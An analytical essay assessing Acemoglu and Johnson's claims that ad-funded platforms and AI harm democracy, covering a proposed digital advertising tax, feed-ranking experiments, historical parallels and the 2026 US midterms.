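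Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, followed about 16,000 American voters and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to read them. If most people don't want such material, a larger supply may mainly reach those who already consume a lot of it. That would limit the likely effect on national opinion more than the risk of violence, since a small group can do a great deal of harm.

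The law professor Nathaniel Persily (2024) makes a broader objection in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, where he argues that AI helps good and bad actors alike do what they have always wanted to do. It lets a foreign intelligence agency write propaganda in a language its staff don't speak, but it also lets a poorly funded challenger produce campaign material to compete with a rich incumbent. Persily wrote shortly before the American election, when thousands of deepfakes about it were already circulating, but he judged the panic over AI a bigger problem for democracy than the images. Capraro and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that labels on AI content may make people doubt true content as well.

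Johnson's best reply to Persily is that platforms do not treat the two sides equally. If an algorithm promotes whatever provokes the strongest reaction, AI will help a demagogue more than a careful candidate with the same tools. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence about how platforms rank posts.

In *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue for shifting attention from the 2024 elections to slower dangers. Two are close to Johnson's concerns: that AI will concentrate wealth and power until only the facade of democracy remains, and that it will further weaken the finances of trustworthy media.

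### The proposed tax

Acemoglu and Johnson want a digital advertising tax high enough to make companies abandon the ad model. The tax would take 50% of a company's annual digital ad revenue above $500 million, at first counting only revenue generated in the United States. Subscription revenue would be exempt. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinationals can easily move their profits to low-tax countries such as Ireland or Bermuda.

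The economist Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize in 2018, had published a similar plan in 2021. Like Acemoglu and Johnson, he would tax revenue and wants companies to avoid the tax by changing how they operate. But his rate is zero below $5 billion and climbs to more than 70% above $60 billion, because his main target is the political power of the largest firms. Acemoglu and Johnson object to digital advertising itself and think smaller platforms can do the same damage.

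A company with $2 billion of American ad revenue would owe $750 million on the $1.5 billion above their threshold. Under Romer's plan it would owe nothing. The plans also differ in how they treat a company that splits in half.

| | Acemoglu and Johnson | Romer |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on $2 billion of ad revenue | $0.75 billion | nothing |
| Tax on $60 billion of ad revenue | $29.75 billion | about $22 billion |
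| Tax saved if the $60 billion company splits in half | $0.25 billion | about $12 billion |

Suppose the $2 billion company has 50 million American users, each worth $40 a year in ads. After the tax it keeps $1.25 billion, or $25 per user. If only one user in ten would pay for a subscription, and the rest left, the company would have to charge each subscriber $400 a year to match its ad revenue before the tax, but only $250 to match its ad revenue after it. The tax therefore lowers the necessary price from about $33 a month to about $21. That makes it easier to switch from ads to subscriptions, but $21 a month is still a lot for a social network.

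The tax could also put a company out of business. If the same company makes a 30% profit, or $600 million, a $750 million tax would turn that into a $150 million loss. It would have to find another source of income, shrink or close. Acemoglu and Johnson intend the tax to put pressure on platforms, but the pressure would be greatest on those with thin margins, which do not include Meta and Google.

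### Objections to the tax

Companies might pass the tax on to advertisers. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* gives the example of a local restaurant that ends up paying more to advertise while the platform doesn't change. At a rate of 50%, companies look unlikely to pass on all of the tax. The $2 billion company would need to raise its ad revenue to $3.5 billion to keep as much as it does now. Platforms that sell ads by auction can't simply add the tax to the price, because advertisers will only bid what an ad is worth to them. Small businesses would still suffer if cheap targeted ads became scarce.

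The tax might also reduce free access to information. Ads let people who cannot or will not pay use search engines, social networks and news sites. The tax could make misinformation worse if reliable outlets moved behind paywalls while propagandists, who have other reasons to publish, stayed free. Acemoglu and Johnson say they want to discourage news organisations such as the *New York Times* from manipulating readers. But the paper's owner earned only about $318 million from digital ads in 2023, too little to owe the tax. Acemoglu also hopes the tax would make room for free, donation-funded sites like Wikipedia.

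Paying readers can reward outrage too. Acemoglu and Johnson cite Substack, which sells newsletter subscriptions, as a business that their proposed advertising tax would spare. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that anti-vaccine writers were earning at least $2.5 million a year on Substack. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge in their book that echo chambers can form on subscription platforms and that companies may find new ways to profit from misinformation. Subscriptions would probably reduce compulsive use more than misinformation, because a subscriber pays the same for ten minutes as for three hours, which gives the platform less reason to keep people scrolling.

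### Breaking up the platforms

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that if a government split Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to increase competition, the three companies would still compete for attention with the same business model, and might even become more aggressive.

They still support break-ups. The book calls break-ups an important part of redirecting technology, because a few companies now decide which innovations get developed, but says other policies are needed too. In a March 2023 article in Diplomatic Courier, the two economists combined break-ups with a right for users to take their social networks to another platform, much as people keep a phone number when they change carrier. They described the ad tax as "even more" important. They would also make platforms legally responsible for content their algorithms recommend, though not for everything users post.

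Romer chose a tax partly because he expected antitrust cases to take years and then fail in court. One such case did fail in November 2025, when a federal judge ruled against the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Existing taxes

No government has tried anything close to a 50% rate. Maryland passed the first digital ad tax in the United States in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. Unlike Acemoglu and Johnson's plan, it exempts news outlets. According to Brookings, the state collected about $93 million for 2022 and $82.5 million for 2023 and set the money aside for education. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the law's ban on passing the tax on to customers through a separate charge, because the ban restricted companies' speech. The court left the rest of the law in place. Plaintiffs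 in other lawsuits argue that the tax illegally discriminates against online business.

Several European countries tax digital services more broadly, also at low rates, such as Austria's 5%. The Trump administration opposes these taxes as unfair to American companies, and Canada withdrew a planned 3% tax in 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Acemoglu and Johnson had expected other democracies to be even more willing than the United States to act, since most of the companies affected are American, but they underestimated how hard the US government would defend those companies.

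In May 2026, Nick Johnson urged American states to reconsider their long-standing sales tax exemptions for advertising in *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age*, a report for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. One of his main reasons is that states need money for public services. But a state that relies on advertising for that money has a reason to want the industry to keep growing, whereas Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want a tax to curb that growth.

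## Whether digital technology erodes democratic debate

Johnson wants to tax digital advertising partly because of its effect on politics. He told Le Moel (2024), in *Are tech billionaires hijacking our future*, that ad-funded platforms want people "worked up and angry at other people", and that this is "terrible for democracy". In the 2025 interview with Edwards, he claims more broadly that digital technology "has undermined our ability to have debates". He thinks yelling at strangers online is no substitute for meeting people and looking for something to agree on.

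This claim is about the quality of political argument. People can post as many opinions as they like and still fail to persuade anyone or reach a compromise. Johnson hedged the claim, saying that digital technology had "to some degree begun" to undermine institutions. Acemoglu and Johnson are much less guarded in their book, where they write that AI is "choking democracy".

### The public sphere

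Acemoglu and Johnson take their standard for good debate from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. His *public sphere* consists of forums where people form associations and discuss matters of general interest without regard to rank, and through which their opinions can influence policy. His models were British coffeehouses and French salons. Acemoglu and Johnson chose this standard because they think democracy depends on officials hearing many voices, including those of ordinary people. They add that the public sphere works best when people meet over a range of cross-cutting issues, so that two neighbours who disagree about taxes, for example, may agree about a school.

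They argue that democracy needs ordinary people to debate across their differences and be heard. In their view, platforms that profit from engagement reward outrage and separate people into groups that rarely meet. Tech leaders under the AI illusion also believe that many important decisions are too complex for the public, so they treat political talk as something "to be manipulated and harvested". On this account, debate gets worse as a result, and fewer people take a real part in politics.

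The coffeehouse is an awkward baseline, because few women or poor people had a voice there. The philosopher Nancy Fraser made this objection in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990). "Undermined" implies a decline, but a platform can fall well short of Habermas's ideal without being worse than what came before it. Johnson seems to have the mid-twentieth century in mind, when a few newspapers and broadcasters decided which voices most Americans heard.

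Acemoglu and Johnson also borrow the philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning that people bombarded with falsehoods stop believing any news. Arendt was thinking chiefly of totalitarian governments, which can make lies hard to escape. The average Facebook user, by contrast, was not being bombarded. In a large American sample from late 2020, sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation supplied only 0.76% of what people saw. A few users see far more than that, and people may also lose trust because they keep hearing that falsehoods are everywhere.

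### Experiments on feeds

That figure comes from Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which reports one of several experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election. The experiment included 23,377 people. For three months, the researchers reduced the share of users' feeds that came from friends, pages and groups on their own political side from about 54% to 36%. These users saw less uncivil material, but their dislike of the other party, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims did not measurably change. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

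Another of the Meta experiments replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP at George Washington University. Again, their attitudes did not detectably change.

These results came out shortly after *Power and Progress* and are evidence against its account of platforms. But the experiments overlapped with the weeks after the election when, as the book describes, Facebook stopped promoting misleading stories. The comparison group's feed was probably calmer than usual too, leaving the researchers less to improve.

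Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found another reason switching an algorithm off might do little. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after it was switched off.

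Only about a quarter of users had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users. A change of opinion also doesn't show that debate has failed, since debate is meant to change minds. The algorithm's selection of posts is more relevant to Johnson's claim. It showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Yet switching feeds in either direction did not affect hostility between the parties.

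Changing how many hostile posts people saw did affect their feelings towards the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed attitudes such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. For a week before the 2024 election, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that the American public took about three years to cool by as much.

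This experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, is the best evidence that feeds can set people against each other. It is weaker evidence that engagement is the reason. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five gentler ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible outlets. Across 9,386 users, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, but the overall measure of polarization fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People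 spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a less divisive feed need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform. If that is right, companies could do much of what Johnson wants without giving up advertising.

None of this settles whether social media has damaged debate in a whole society. An experiment changes the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a senator has learned to write insulting posts because they spread, that behaviour reaches both the treatment and control groups, through television and Congress as well as X, so comparing the groups misses its effect. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because the people who write posts would adapt. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture effects that build up over years.

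The experiments also don't measure what Johnson is talking about. A thermometer question measures how warmly someone feels towards Republicans, not whether that person has recently argued with one or whether anyone in government was listening.

Comparing countries can show long-run effects, though less clearly. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared twelve rich democracies over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. Hostility between parties rose fastest in the United States and fell in six of the others, although people in all twelve had the internet. The political scientist Ansell gives one likely reason in his lecture slides, *Acemoglu on AI, Democracy & Liberty*, which is that polarization in legislatures depends largely on electoral rules. He also suspects that social media has stronger effects in English-speaking countries. Digital technology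 may still make American politics worse, but it can't be the whole explanation for the growing hostility between parties there.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

Acemoglu and Johnson cite a Facebook experiment on nearly 700,000 users as a sign of the industry's "antidemocratic impulse". The company hid some positive or negative posts from people's feeds for a week, "with lasting adverse effects". They date the experiment to 2014, when the paper on it came out, but Facebook ran it in January 2012.

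The paper, by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, does not support that phrase. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand. The share of negative words rose by 0.04 points, or one word in 2,500. The standardised effects are 0.02 and 0.001, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. People who saw fewer negative posts became very slightly more positive, which is not an adverse effect.

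The researchers also did not show that the effects lasted. They counted words during the week of the experiment and never measured how people felt. Their one finding about later days is that people who had seen fewer emotional posts, positive or negative, were less expressive. They fairly pointed out that tiny effects add up on a network of Facebook's size, but that does not show that the effects last.

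The complaint about consent is stronger. Facebook did not ask these users for consent, and the paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Verma also noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the verdict as harsher than it was. Still, regardless of any effect on users' moods, the episode is decent evidence for what they say about the industry's attitude to the public.

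### Father Coughlin and the radio

*Power and Progress* compares social media with radio, which raised similar worries earlier. In the 1930s Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, drew tens of millions of listeners with attacks on bankers, President Roosevelt and, increasingly, Jews. The economist Tianyi Wang measured his influence in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021). Hills and other terrain gave some counties a better signal from Coughlin's transmitters than others, regardless of their politics. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was roughly two percentage points lower. Those counties were also more likely to form a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

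Coughlin lost his audience because broadcasters stopped carrying him. Some stations dropped him after he blamed Jews for their own persecution in a November 1938 broadcast. The next year the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code that restricted the sale of airtime for controversial views, and by 1940 he was off the air. In 1949 federal regulators adopted the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to present contrasting views on public issues until 1987.

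Roosevelt also used radio for his fireside chats, so the fault lay less in radio than in the rules about who could buy airtime. This fits Johnson's view that societies choose what a technology does to them. It fits less well with his focus on advertising, because Coughlin paid for his airtime with listeners' donations and used anger to attract an audience without personal data or a ranking algorithm.

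The remedy used for radio isn't easy to copy either. Radio stations needed a federal licence and frequencies were limited, so a few owners could keep a speaker off the air. That is close to the opposite of Habermas's coffeehouse. According to *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, Acemoglu and Johnson favour a modern fairness doctrine for social media. Someone would have to decide which accounts it covers and what counts as balance.

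### Inequality and populism

Johnson also offers an economic explanation for the state of democracy, independent of social media. When an economy fails to provide good jobs, people become disappointed with the system that promised them. He told Le Moel that he had heard this frustration even in prosperous parts of France. He traces the anger behind American populism to the inequality that has grown since 1980, which AI could worsen by automating more of the work that less educated people do.

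There is evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from an older technology, industrial robots. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to these robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Johnson's historical argument is weaker. He said that the United States avoided this kind of populism in the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, mainly because wages rose and the middle class grew. Coughlin is an obvious counterexample, although his popularity during the Depression fits the idea that hardship makes people angry.

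The distinction matters for policy. If people are angry because of their jobs, calmer social media feeds won't remove the cause, and an advertising tax will do little for democracy. Better jobs, in turn, may not help much if the feeds are the main problem. Johnson accepts both explanations, which is reasonable, but his overall view is hard to test because a rise in populism fits either one.

### The vision oligarchy

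Edwards asked Johnson whether he worried about an oligarchy of technology companies. "Perhaps not oligarchy in the traditional sense," Johnson replied. He meant a *vision oligarchy*, the book's term for a few people who control the idea of what technology can and should be. He said he had nothing against them personally, but asked whether "1 or 2 or 10 people" should drive the discussion.

Reason's reviewer finds it hard to believe that technology companies have mesmerised everyone, since journalists and pressure groups have attacked them for years. This is a good point about public opinion, but Johnson is mostly concerned with the companies' power to decide what to build, which they can have even when they are unpopular.

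In *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse*, a *New York Times* article of June 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) wrote that Microsoft and Google had "seized a large lead" in AI, and that control of information by a few leads to political and economic oppression. They gave the example of medieval clergy and nobles, who had used their literacy in this way. With AI, they argued, people would come to rely on a single, supposedly definitive answer, with no easy way to check its sources. Karl Marx's nineteenth-century prediction of permanent monopolies had proved wrong because new firms kept appearing, but they argued that generative AI requires more money than textile mills did.

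As a forecast about two companies, this has held up poorly. The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The article treated ChatGPT as Microsoft's, but OpenAI makes it. Anyone with the hardware can also run Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranked it first among openly available models. Chatbots now often link to their sources, though users must choose to follow the links.

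The point about deep pockets has held up better. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic, so both companies in the 2023 warning own part of a rival. A few products also reach a very large audience. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Having four or five firms compete for users is clearly better than having two, but it may not give the public much more say. Johnson's objection to a narrow vision would still apply if all five companies wanted to build the same thing.

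### Whose preferences, and whose democracy

Reason's main criticism is that Acemoglu and Johnson want to replace the tech leaders' preferences with their own. Acemoglu and Johnson accuse those leaders of thinking that most people don't understand what is good for them, but themselves argue that most people fall for misinformation and don't know how companies will use their data. The reviewer adds that information technology has helped "the raucous average citizen" at the expense of the old media elite. The figures from X, which show a feed with more activists and fewer news organisations, are consistent with this. Whether that change is a decline in democratic debate depends partly on one's opinion of newspapers.

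The charge has some force, because Johnson compares digital advertising to tobacco and junk food, which people tax because they think others consume too much of them. But he is asking legislatures to pass the tax, and voters can remove legislators, whereas Facebook's users had no such power over the emotion experiment. Johnson's position would be harder to defend if the public understood his arguments and still preferred free services with ads. He says the terrain should be "contested", which ought to mean accepting that result.

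More seriously, his remedy looks circular, because countervailing powers need democracy and, by his own account, democracy is failing. Acemoglu and Johnson partly admit this in the book when they write that it is becoming harder to hope for such powers in the West. Yet the optimism Johnson expressed to Nesterak depends on the United States being "a deeply democratic" society. The two statements are consistent only if the damage is partial. That position is sensible and matches his hedged wording of 2025, but it means giving up the language about choking.

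In their book, Acemoglu and Johnson answer the circularity with the campaign for HIV research. The campaign shows that a group can win without a healthy public sphere, since few people with AIDS got a fair hearing in the 1980s. Acemoglu and Johnson say public attitudes shifted before campaigners organised, and they credit the 1993 film *Philadelphia* with part of that shift. But the activist group ACT UP was besieging the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, five years before the film. Organised anger contributed a lot to the campaign's success. So a movement against surveillance or manipulation might not have to wait for calmer debate, and might be angry itself.

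The American midterm elections of November 2026 partly tested whether voters can still take up a question like this. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour stronger safety rules did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), in the publication Transformer. This suggests that the public can still argue about technology and that the industry cannot buy whatever politics it wants.

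The election is only a partial test, because AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The issues that reached voters were mostly ones they could see at home or in their pay, and facial recognition and the advertising model are more remote. Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, but any bill the new Congress passes will need President Trump's signature.
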